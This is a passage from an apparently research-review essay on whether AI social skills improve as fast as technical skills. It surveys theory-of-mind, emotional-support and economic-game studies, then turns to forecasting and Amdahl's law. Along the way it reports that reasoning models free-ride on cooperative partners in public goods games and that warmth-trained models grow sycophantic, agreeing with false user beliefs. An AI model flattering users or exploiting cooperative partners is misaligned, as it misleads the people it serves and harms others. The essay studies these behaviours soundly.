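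*PerSo* (2026) tests how well models understand persuasion scenarios and how well they behave in them, and its results suggest that understanding and behaviour can also improve at different rates within one social task. In most model families, the models that did better on one part also did better on the other. Among Google's Gemma models, however, behaviour scores differed by 10.5 percentage points between the smallest and largest versions, compared with about 8.4 for understanding. That 2-point difference in gains is small, but some models also ranked differently on the two parts. The emotional skills in AttuneBench were only weakly linked too, so a single "social" score may hide as much variation between skills as a single score for general capability does.

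### Uneven progress without a social test

The title of the 2026 paper *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* suggests that it addresses whether AI skills advance at the same pace. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues first gave six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard intelligence test, that cover verbal comprehension, working memory and reasoning about pictures. The models generally scored above the 98th percentile of people on verbal comprehension and working memory, while all but one scored below the 1st percentile on reasoning about pictures.

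The models had too little room to improve on the verbal questions, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a harder battery of 428 questions in nine parts. One part tests rare words, and four test memory for sequences of up to 1,600 items. The rest cover algebra in words, the same algebra in pictures, visual patterns, and objects with something missing. The study's closest thing to a social test is a Wechsler subtest that includes questions about social conventions. The researchers treated it as part of verbal ability, and the new battery has no equivalent.

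From Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the odds of a correct answer in the study rose more than fiftyfold. The models improved much faster at algebra in words than at the same algebra in pictures, and they barely improved at noticing missing objects. A general measure can therefore rise quickly even when one of the skills it includes barely improves. However, the gap the study found is between verbal and visual skill, and it provides no evidence about social skill.

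The study's design is more useful than its results for the social question. Both versions of the algebra problems use the same equations, so a difference in results must come mostly from how the researchers presented the problems. A mathematics exam and a role-play differ in almost every respect, so comparing them offers no such control.

### Scores that rise over time

Newer models tend to score higher on nearly everything, and any two series that rise over time will correlate. For example, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, but the correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age.

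The same thing can happen with models. In this invented example, five successive models improve by an average of 15 points per model in mathematics and 4 in social skill:

| | Mathematics score | Social score | Mathematics compared with trend | Social compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 29 | 55 | +4 | +1 |
| Model 2 | 36 | 56 | −4 | −2 |
| Model 3 | 55 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 66 | 68 | −4 | +2 |
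| Model 5 | 89 | 69 | +4 | −1 |

The raw scores have a correlation of 0.96. The last two columns show how far each score lies above or below its series' line of best fit, and these distances have a correlation of 0. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date is no more likely than any other to be unusually good socially.

Krakauer removed the trends from real scores in this way. On the five-test battery, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations remained positive, so the link among technical skills is more than a side effect of time. The same calculation would show whether technical skills are still linked to social skill after the trends are removed.

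Removing the trends also removes the gap in pace, which in the example is the difference between 15 points per model and 4. It also removes the effect of any common cause that grew steadily, such as computing power, so a correlation of 0 afterwards doesn't prove that the two skills improve for unrelated reasons.

### What a sound comparison would need

To find out whether social scores rise with general capability, researchers would have to give the same series of models, from oldest to newest, both technical and social tests, with questions hard enough for the newest model and easy enough for the oldest. They would need at least two tests of each social skill, because if two tests of the same skill disagree, neither can show much about how that skill relates to mathematical ability. At least one test should measure how models behave with a live partner. Researchers would also have to keep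 the instructions, tools and thinking time the same for every model.

Each release period should include models from several developers. Otherwise, a change in one company's priorities could look like a change in AI as a whole. Hardy and colleagues also warn that many entries on open leaderboards are modified copies of a few base models, so a thousand entries may contain far fewer independent observations. Even 30 independent models would give only a rough answer, since an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7.

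The analysis should report the rates at which social scores and general capability improve, on several scales, and, separately, the correlation between them after accounting for release date and model size. It should also give the results for the leading models alone, so that very weak ones don't determine the answer.

Pairs of matched questions, like the two versions of the algebra, would help find the cause of any gap. In one version, a courier moves a parcel while the depot's scanner is switched off, and the model must say where the database lists it. In the other, the courier moves it while Priya is at lunch, and the model must say where she thinks it is. Both answers are the parcel's old location, because the scanner didn't record the move and Priya didn't see it. If successive models improved faster on the database version, the difference would probably come from having to reason about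 a person.

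## Whether training for reasoning improves social skill

A program could mark both versions of the parcel question, because each has one right answer, but it couldn't mark a message telling Priya that the parcel is lost. Several research teams see this difference as a reason technical skill may improve faster than social skill.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For a mathematics problem, one common version works roughly like this:

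1. The model writes eight solutions to the same problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
3. Two solutions are right, so the average reward is 0.25. Training makes those two, which scored 0.75 above the average, more likely. It makes the other six, which scored 0.25 below it, less likely.
4. The process repeats with other problems.

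In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Nobody has to read the answers, so developers can run as much of this training as their computing budget allows.

Suppose a user writes that her father died on Monday. No program can check the model's replies against a correct one, because there isn't one. Developers can instead ask people which reply they prefer, or use a second model to imitate those preferences. The reward then measures what the rater likes, which may not be what helps the user. For example, a rater who sees only one exchange may prefer a thorough reply with five suggestions, which would train the model to write replies like that.

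In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also note that a single score at the end of a longer conversation doesn't show which message helped. If the model's second reply comforted the other person and its fourth upset them, standard training gives both replies the same credit.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Microsoft Research's measure of how much value an agent wins for a buyer is simple arithmetic, so it could easily serve as a training reward, yet models scored near zero on it. A checkable reward helps only if developers train on it. Uneven progress may therefore reflect developers' priorities as much as the nature of the tasks.

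Many theory-of-mind test questions have checkable answers, as problems in mathematics and code do. If training on those problems teaches a model to think carefully about any subject, its scores on theory-of-mind tests should rise too.

### Two studies of theory of mind

Gong and colleagues tested this with nine models on three sets of multiple-choice questions: Hi-ToM (nested beliefs), ToMBench (mostly short stories) and ToMATO (conversations between role-playing models). In one ToMATO conversation, Liam tells his old friend Ethan that he can see something is bothering Ethan, and the model being tested has to choose how Liam feels as he says it.

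The nine models form five pairs. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
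| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

Reasoning raised scores in every pair on ToMBench and lowered them in every pair on ToMATO, by about 3 points on average in each case. On Hi-ToM it lowered scores in three pairs and raised them in two, with changes of up to 14 points in either direction. Reasoning models have a clear lead in mathematics and code, but not on these tests.

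Gong and colleagues argue that long deliberation hurts performance on complex questions. When they raised o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its Hi-ToM score fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. DeepSeek R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were mostly very long, and their most common length was 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

A limit on response length may be a simpler explanation for part of this. Wherever they could, Gong and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters in English. R1's errors cluster at about the length where this limit would have cut it off before it answered. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score without thinking, as one would expect if many of the original failures were unfinished answers. The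 limit is less likely to explain the losses on ToMATO, where the errors don't cluster in the same way.

Some reasoning clearly helped on Hi-ToM. When Gong and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, to think step by step, its score rose from 66.5% to 72.3%. They recommend that models adapt the amount of thinking to the question, partly because models seemed to solve different problems with thinking than without it. Of about 240 fourth-order questions, Qwen3-32B solved 49 only with thinking, 39 only without it and 58 both ways. If success with thinking were unrelated to success without it, the model would have solved only about 43 both ways, so much of the apparent difference in strengths may be luck.

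Gong and colleagues' explanation also fits some of the results better than others. They blame the "weakly verifiable nature" of theory of mind. A model can check each step in mathematics, they argue, but in social reasoning extra thought tends to add noise. This may be true of Liam's feelings. But the largest losses occurred on Hi-ToM, the test where reasoning is easiest to check. Its stories mostly list who enters a room, who moves an object and who leaves, so a careful reader can check every step.

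De Haan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a much smaller experiment. Claude was the only model they could test with thinking both on and off. On their new versions of Ullman's altered stories, it earned 71% of the available points with thinking and 50% without. It did better with thinking on six of the 14 questions and worse on none. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and earned half the points.

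Thinking made no overall difference on the classic Sally-Anne stories and the Strange Stories, because Claude already scored at or near the maximum without it. On a set of true-or-false questions about longer stories, Claude scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more robust without giving it a new ability. They draw on earlier research which found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly helps a model find, on the first attempt, answers it could already reach in many attempts. Jake's box fits this account, since Claude needed only one further question to find the right answer. A proper test, which De Haan and colleagues propose for future work, would let the model from before the reasoning training answer each question many times and count the questions it gets right at least once.

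De Haan and colleagues also cite the FANToM results in which o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 far outscored GPT-4o under the strict scoring rule. But some reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o's 11%: o1-mini scored 9.4%, and o3-mini scored no more than 1.9%, even with high reasoning effort. De Haan and colleagues class both as distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers, and have no satisfactory explanation for their low scores.

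| | Gong and colleagues | De Haan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Newest models tested | o3, o4-mini, Qwen3 | GPT-5, Claude |
| Type of question | Multiple choice, with many questions per test | Short stories with few questions, plus other researchers' results |
| Same model with and without thinking | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | Claude |
| Room for improvement | Large on Hi-ToM, moderate elsewhere | Almost none, except on the altered stories |
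| Effect of reasoning | Positive, negative or mixed, depending on the test | Positive on the altered stories |

The two studies conflict mostly in their titles and conclusions. Thinking helped on short stories that contain a trap and on ToMBench, which consists largely of short stories. Its effect was unreliable on nested beliefs and slightly negative on conversations. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

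Comparisons with thinking on and off also measure only the effect of writing out thoughts before an answer, not the full effect of reasoning training. A model with thinking switched off has still been through that training, which may have changed how it answers in both modes.

### Emotional support: a claim and its withdrawal

A multiple-choice test shows little about how a model treats someone who is upset. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months, in conversations about grief, loneliness, trauma and similar troubles. GPT-5.5 played the person seeking support for three turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each model from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including whether it named the person's feelings accurately and whether it avoided unrequested advice.

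An earlier version of their analysis concluded that reasoning harms emotional support. It rested on three comparisons between a reasoning model and a chat model from the same developer:

| Reasoning model | Chat model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-5.4 | −2.21 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.92 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | −2.74 |

These gaps are large for a ten-point scale, and all are in the same direction. But the models in each pair differ in more than reasoning. GPT-5.4 is much newer than o3, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is newer than R1. Huang and colleagues also found that newer generations usually give better support. Among Qwen models with about 27 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), the score rose by 3.07 points between generations. An older reasoning model could therefore trail a newer chat model by 2 points even if reasoning had no effect.

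To remove this confounding, Huang and colleagues ran each of 11 models with thinking on and off, using the same 24 to 27 scenarios. With thinking on, three models did significantly better (Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.33 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.15 and Qwen3.5-27B by 1.51), and none did significantly worse. The average change across all 11 was +0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to +0.57, and they withdrew the claim.

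The interval is narrow enough to rule out an average loss of 2 points, but it allows for a modest benefit or a harm of about a sixth of a point. Qwen3.5-27B's improvement, one of the three, should be treated with some caution. In another part of the study, the model leaked its private "thinking process" into 28% of its conversations, so its gain may partly depend on where those notes ended up. As noted above, the test found no large harm from the act of thinking, but it did not measure the effect of reasoning training.

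The same study found one large decline between successive models. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for holding back advice fell by 2.44 points, while the average across all nine qualities fell by only 0.32. In one scenario, a shop owner whose friend of 20 years has betrayed a confidence says he doesn't need a "huddle script". GPT-5 replied with sympathy, followed by three bullet points of things to do.

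Huang and colleagues hypothesize that training on preferences taught GPT-5 to solve problems when it should listen, which is one way a stand-in reward could go wrong. But GPT-5 is also a reasoning model and GPT-4.1 isn't, so this comparison, like the withdrawn one, can't separate the effect of preference training from that of reasoning training. GPT-5 could still listen when told to. An instruction to reflect and validate, and to give advice only on request, raised its score by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level. Its successor, GPT-5.4, regained 1.71 points without the instruction.

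All these scores come from model judges, and they correlate only weakly with what people felt. Huang and colleagues also had the judge score 65 real conversations between people seeking support and people giving it. Its scores correlated at 0.40 with the supporters' ratings of their own relevance, at 0.17 with the seekers' ratings of the supporters' empathy, and at 0.06 with how much the seekers' distress had eased. Most of the people's ratings were near the top of a five-point scale, which lowers any correlation, but a correlation of 0.06 is no evidence that a higher score means more comfort.

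### Cooperation in reasoning models

Reasoning seems to have a clearer effect on how models act when their own gain conflicts with the group's. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses several economic games, including the public goods game. In that game, four players each decide whether to put their points into a shared pot or keep them. The pot doubles, and all four share it equally.

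Suppose each player starts with 100 points. If everyone contributes, each ends with 200. If one player keeps the 100 points while the others contribute, the pot doubles from 300 to 600 and each player gets 150 from it. The free-rider ends with 250 and the contributors with 150. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 100.

Each model played a single round of this game, and of the Prisoner's Dilemma, 100 times. The table gives the number of times it cooperated:

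| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

Cooperation fell in every row. The drop was by far the smallest in Claude's row, apart from DeepSeek's in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there was almost no cooperation to begin with. Claude's is also the only row that compares a model with itself. The other rows compare separate models, so factors other than reasoning may contribute to the differences, as with emotional support.

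Li and Shirado's second comparison avoids this problem. When they made GPT-4o work through the decision in 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first choice also cut cooperation by more than half. The model stayed the same, so the procedure must have caused the drop. But GPT-4o had written the steps, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that follows such a step is carrying out a selfish plan, which isn't quite the same as becoming selfish by thinking harder.

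Keeping the points is also the choice that earns the most points in a single round, so o1 may simply have understood the game. The repeated version is better evidence of a social failure. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on, and the group as a whole earned less. The players knew only that future interactions were uncertain, so they couldn't plan for ten rounds.

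*Corrupted by Reasoning (2025)* also found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. Both studies used early reasoning models. Affonso later found that cooperation rose in some model families and fell in others, so it is doubtful that every new reasoning model is less cooperative.

What a model reasons about may matter more than how much it reasons. GPT-4 coordinated better in the Battle of the Sexes when it first had to predict its partner's move, whereas GPT-4o cooperated less after comparing its own payoffs. In *SI-Bench*, having models follow a prescribed analysis of the other person did not reliably improve their replies.

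### Warmth and accuracy

If training for reasoning doesn't reliably make models more pleasant to talk to, developers could train them for warmth instead. But *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that this also makes them more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users or flatter them.

The instructions for making answers warmer required each rewritten answer to preserve every factual detail, keep code and quotations exactly as they were, and stay close to the original length. Only the manner was meant to change, through caring language, reassurance, an informal style and validation of the person's feelings. This makes the result more troubling than if the warm answers had contained errors for the model to copy. A possible explanation is that a model trained to reassure people in its tone also starts to reassure them that their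 facts are right. For example, if a user says he is sad and that antibiotics will cure his cold, agreeing with him would be soothing but inaccurate.

But the finding concerns a warm style, which is only a small part of social skill. A good friend sometimes withholds reassurance, and a doctor who breaks bad news well is both kind and accurate. A model that validates everything would probably lose points on both EQ-Bench and SESI. The result is a reason to be careful about rewarding warmth by itself, but it doesn't show whether a model can become more socially skilled and stay accurate.

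### Training social skill directly

Zhu and colleagues try to give social training the kind of automatic reward that mathematics has. In EIBench, a language model plays a person in a scene and keeps two running numbers from 0 to 100, one for how upset the person is and one for how much they trust the other side. After each reply it updates both. The 2,222 scenes, of which 213 are for testing, come in four kinds:

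- **Support:** the person is distressed by something in their life.
- **Defense:** the person pushes for something the model should refuse, and it has to stay both firm and warm.
- **Repair:** the model has made a mistake and has to regain the person's trust.
- **Charm:** the model starts a conversation with a stranger and tries to build rapport.

Each scene has a starting state, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure. The score on each number is the share of the distance covered from the start towards the good outcome, or, with a minus sign, towards the failure:

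score = (final − start) / (good outcome − start)

Suppose an angry customer starts at 75 for negative emotion, and the target is 30. If he ends at 48, the score is (48 − 75) / (30 − 75) = 0.6. His trust starts at 15, with a target of 50, and ends at 29, which scores 0.4. With equal weights, the model's overall score is 0.5. The targets are below perfect happiness because a customer whose request has just been refused is unlikely to leave delighted.

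The running numbers also help assign credit to individual replies in a long conversation. A reply that lowers the customer's anger by 10 and raises his trust by 6 gets a reward of 0.08, which is the average of the two changes, divided by 100. The training method uses these rewards to give more credit to the replies that helped, while the final outcome still determines the overall reward.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way. Its average score on the test scenes, multiplied by 100, rose from −22.4 to +22.4. Before training, the simulated people typically ended worse off than they began. Training improved the outcomes a lot, but the simulated people still moved only a little over a fifth of the way towards a good outcome.

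Some of that gain may come from learning what works on this simulator, since the training and the test share the same design. The trained model also gained 12.4 points on SAGE, in which a language model plays someone seeking emotional support, and 20.9% on EQ-Bench 3. These gains are better evidence of a general improvement because both tests are outside the training's own set of scenes.

All three gains still depend on language models to judge which replies are good. Zhu and colleagues had people compare pairs of models to check EIBench's ranking, which supports its use as a benchmark. Showing that training helped would require a different comparison, in which people talk with the model from before and after training, without knowing which is which, and report how they feel. Scores could plausibly rise while people feel no better, because the judge's scores were only weakly related to relief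 in the conversations that Huang and colleagues examined.

*ZenGen* focuses on training models to understand social situations. It first tests which skills a model lacks and creates training material for them. The model then learns by imitating good answers, by receiving guidance from another model on its own answers, and by reinforcement learning with rewards based on a list of criteria. The trained models beat the versions they started from across five benchmarks of social cognition, and the 27-billion-parameter model had the best average score of all the models compared.

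The team built SoMBench on the same view of which skills matter, so the established benchmarks are a more independent check. Those are still tests, though, and a model that has become better at choosing the right answer about Liam and Ethan may be no better at talking to people like them.

*ZenGen* also reports improving models without training them. Depending on the question, software around the model supplied a procedure to follow, a record of what each character knows, lessons from earlier cases or relevant social norms. The full system raised scores in 14 of 15 combinations of five models and three tests. Like the instruction that stopped GPT-5 from giving unwanted advice, these gains suggest that models have some social ability they don't use by default.

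## What uneven progress means for forecasts

Long before there were chatbots to test, forecasters had to guess how soon machines would acquire social ability. Their record is useful now because the trends people extrapolate today come mostly from software and science. If social skill improves more slowly, dates based on those trends will be too early for any job or milestone that depends on it.

### Social intelligence as a bottleneck

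In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne argued that technology could already automate almost any task for which there was enough data, with three exceptions: social tasks such as negotiation, persuasion and care; creative work; and the perception and handling of objects in untidy surroundings. They thought that, within "the next decade or two", computers were unlikely to take over jobs that rely heavily on any of the three.

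Frey and Osborne included social work because computers struggled to recognise natural emotion in real time and struggled even more to respond to it sensibly. Chatbots also kept failing to convince judges they were human in typed conversation at an annual Turing test competition. Frey and Osborne attributed this to the chatbots' lack of common-sense knowledge, which people have but find difficult to put into words.

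To turn this into a forecast, they and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, choosing those they felt surest about. They then took nine ratings from O\*NET, a US government database of what each occupation requires. Four of the nine represented social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. They trained a statistical classifier on the ratings and labels for the 70 occupations, then used it to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the study.

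Occupations with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47% of US employment. Frey and Osborne meant that computers could potentially do these jobs after some unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", but the figure became famous as a prediction of job losses. Telemarketers and cashiers were in the high-risk group although they deal with people all day, because their work doesn't require much social intelligence. The classifier reproduced the researchers' hand labels well, which shows that the labels were consistent but not that they were correct.

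A decade later, Frey and Osborne revised their forecast in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They now thought AI could potentially do any social task that people can do remotely, and they expected telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to disappear. They still thought long-standing relationships that benefit from meeting in person were safe from automation. Language models have no bodies, and a firm that lets one handle an important client risks its reputation if the model makes something up. They cite Amazon, which gives leading brands such as Nestlé a human account manager but uses AI to negotiate smaller contracts.

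In 2013, the bottleneck was that machines couldn't do social work. In the reappraisal, machines may be able to do a good deal of it, but the bottleneck is that people value the presence of another person and trust them more. Better scores on tests like EQ-Bench would be evidence that machines are becoming able to do social work, but very weak evidence about whether people will still want a human to do it, because a client may prefer a human account manager even to an equally tactful machine.

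Both forecasts have a mixed record. Chatbots' failure at the Turing test was a fair example in 2013, but by 2025 GPT-4.5 convinced most judges that it was human when it adopted a persona. The classifier rated software engineering as low risk, but software engineering is now one of the skills at which AI improves fastest. In the reappraisal, Frey and Osborne suggested that language models might be close to their upper limit unless there was a major breakthrough. GPT-5 then scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scale. Training for reasoning may count as that breakthrough, in which case the forecast was right but not very useful.

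According to Deseret News, the consulting firm McKinsey also brought its forecast forward. In 2023 it estimated that AI would reach the top quarter of human ability in several skills, including social and emotional reasoning, 20 to 25 years earlier than it had estimated in 2017. Two revisions in the same direction are a reason to doubt confident claims that social skill is far off, though they don't prove that today's forecasts are also too late.

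### What employers pay for social skill

If social skill is a bottleneck, it should become more valuable as machines make other work cheaper. Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) found signs of this in the United States. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that require a lot of social skill grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of employment, while jobs that require a lot of mathematics but little social skill shrank by 3.3 points. Real hourly wages rose by about 26% in jobs that require a lot of both, compared with 5.9% in jobs that require a lot of mathematics but little social skill.

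Deming also compared two generations of workers at ages 25 to 33. The table shows how much more likely a person was to work full-time, or how much more they earned, if they scored one standard deviation higher on a skill:

| | Late 1980s and 1990s | 2004 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Social skill: chance of full-time work | +0.7 points | +3.0 points |
| Social skill: hourly wage | +2.0% | +3.7% |
| Cognitive skill: hourly wage | +20.3% | +15.1% |

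On this measure, the value of social skill nearly doubled while the value of cognitive skill fell. Cognitive skill still paid about four times as much, so the result is more about how the rewards changed than how large they are.

The measure of social skill is also weak. To compare the generations, Deming had to rely on two questions for each. The older workers had rated how sociable they were as children and as adults, and the younger ones had answered two extroversion items from a personality questionnaire. An outgoing person may still be bad at reading other people. A poor measure usually makes a skill look less valuable than it is, so the true reward for social skill may be higher than the estimate, but part of the estimated reward could be for being outgoing.

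Deming suggests that social skill gained value partly because computers were bad at it. Trade and the move to service industries explain some, but not all, of the growth in jobs that require social skill. The data end in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, so they support the idea that social skill gains value when computers are bad at it, but can't show whether computers still are.

### What current forecasts extrapolate

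METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is among the most widely used trends in AI forecasting. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. The lower bound for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview is 16 hours. Growing from there to 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, would take about 3.4 doublings, or ten months at the faster rate and 22 months at the slower one.

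METR's tasks come mainly from software work, though, and little of that work involves dealing with other people. The extrapolation therefore forecasts when models could complete month-long software projects. It doesn't indicate when a model could work for a month as a family mediator, even though that takes about the same number of hours.

A forecast with several skill axes should be better at showing uneven progress. In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI built a four-axis version of its Capabilities Index. They gave each model four abilities instead of one, and each benchmark four weights for how much it depends on each ability. They also included nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Because the method is Bayesian, it produces a range of plausible values for every ability instead of a single best guess. The researchers then extended the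 recent trend on each axis to see when the best models would pass each human group:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Main projection |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA science questions, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group already |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index | Skilled generalists around August 2026, committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
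| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA | None, because nobody has run these tests on the leading models |

None of the four axes is social. The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most, so a social axis could appear only if the data included social tests. The 39 benchmarks with human scores cover science, mathematics, law, finance, general knowledge, computer use, visual puzzles and common sense. The closest to social tests are probably common-sense benchmarks such as HellaSwag, where the test-taker picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

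The dates are also less certain than they look in the table. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, so they had to add assumptions to get a single set of axes. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the six behind the main projection. In those four runs, the best models are still below the average person in fluid intelligence but are about to pass every human group on agentic tasks. In the other six, the 95% intervals for some dates extend as far as 2035.

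Adding social benchmarks would be a good first step, but the researchers would then need to revise their assumption that a domain expert is at least as good as an average person at every skill. That is reasonable for puzzles and science questions, but a chemist with a doctorate may be no better than anyone else at calming a frightened child. The weak correlation that Bryan and Mayer found between the two kinds of ability suggests that many experts would score about average on a social axis. The human groups for that axis would also have to include people like counsellors and mediators.

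The researchers also assumed that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last, unless the data show otherwise. With few social scores, the estimates would depend largely on this assumption and could show steady social progress that nobody had measured. Real progress isn't always steady. For example, GPT-5 was much worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back unwanted advice.

### A job that is one-fifth social

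Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week, spending 32 on calculations and reports and eight with clients and colleagues. An AI system now does the technical part 100 times faster, while the social part takes as long as before. The technical work shrinks from 32 hours to about 19 minutes, and the whole week's work takes about 8.3 hours. Speeding up 80% of the job by a factor of 100 therefore makes the whole job only about 4.8 times faster.

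The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

Here s is the share of the original hours that stays at human speed, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes. With s = 0.2 and k = 100, the result is 1 / 0.208, or about 4.8. The overall speed-up stays below 5 however fast the technical part becomes, because the eight social hours remain.

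| Change from the starting case | Hours for a week's work | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None (technical work 100 times faster) | 8.32 | 4.8 |
| Technical work 200 times faster | 8.16 | 4.9 |
| Social work also twice as fast | 4.32 | 9.3 |
| Half of the social work no longer needed | 4.32 | 9.3 |
| Only 5% of the original job is social | 2.38 | 16.8 |

Once the technical work is fast, social tasks take up 96% of the remaining time, so speeding up the technical work further saves almost no time. This arithmetic is the basis for the claim that a lack of social skill will hold up automation. The main reply, also based on the table, is that cutting half the meetings saves the same amount of time as doing them all at twice the speed.

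With a speed-up of 4.8, one analyst could produce as many reports as nearly five do now. A social bottleneck can therefore prevent full automation of a job and still leave most of the people who do it without work, if demand for what they produce stays the same.

The calculation assumes that the two kinds of work are separate and that quality stays the same. But an analyst may learn what to calculate by talking to the client. If she spends less time on the figures, she may also understand them less well when the client asks about them.

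### When a milestone needs several skills

Some forecasts estimate when AI will be able to do everything on a list. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of having the necessary technical skill by a certain date, and a 50% chance of having the necessary social skill. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%.

Technical and social skill may not arrive independently, but the chance that both arrive in time is still between 40% and 50%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, social skill arrives in time in 50, so both skills can arrive in at most 50. Technical skill fails to arrive in time in ten. Even if all ten are among the 50 with social skill, both skills still arrive in the other 40.

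A forecaster who looked only at the technical trend would have said 90%. With a 50% chance for the social skills, the chance of having both is 45%, assuming the two are independent. Raising the technical chance from 90% to 99% would increase the joint chance only to 49.5%, whereas raising the social chance from 50% to 60% would increase it to 54%.

Whether skills arrive together matters much more when a forecast requires many of them. If ten skills each have a 90% chance, the chance of getting all ten is 35% if they are independent and 90% if they always arrive together. The true figure is closer to 90% in Epoch AI's "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives everything, but may be closer to 35% in its "contingent" world, where developers work on each skill separately.

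An index can hide this problem by the way it combines skills. The four-axis index adds up a model's abilities before converting the total into a score, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. Suppose a task depends equally on technical and social skill, and a model's abilities relative to the task are +3 and −1. The logistic curve converts their sum, 2, to an expected score of 88%. But if the task requires both skills separately, the model has a 95% chance of succeeding on the technical part and a 27% chance on the social part, which multiply to only a 26% chance of succeeding on both.

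The researchers tried a version that multiplies the chances in this way, but the calculation didn't converge, so they kept the sum. A sum is reasonable for an exam that mixes different kinds of question, but it poorly describes a negotiation in which the agent gets every figure right but insults the other side.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records (superforecasters). Its paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That seems to include psychotherapists, mediators, teachers and sales managers, so a system that surpassed every programmer and mathematician but was only as good as an average therapist wouldn't qualify.

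The median expert in the survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers imply a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), but only roughly, because the two medians may come from different people.

These dates are much later than those on the four-axis index, but the two forecasts are compatible. Models could pass committees of experts on agentic tasks in 2027 and still fall short of a top mediator for many years. The panel may not see social skill as the main obstacle, since the definition is also demanding in law, management and research. The Institute itself has noted that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

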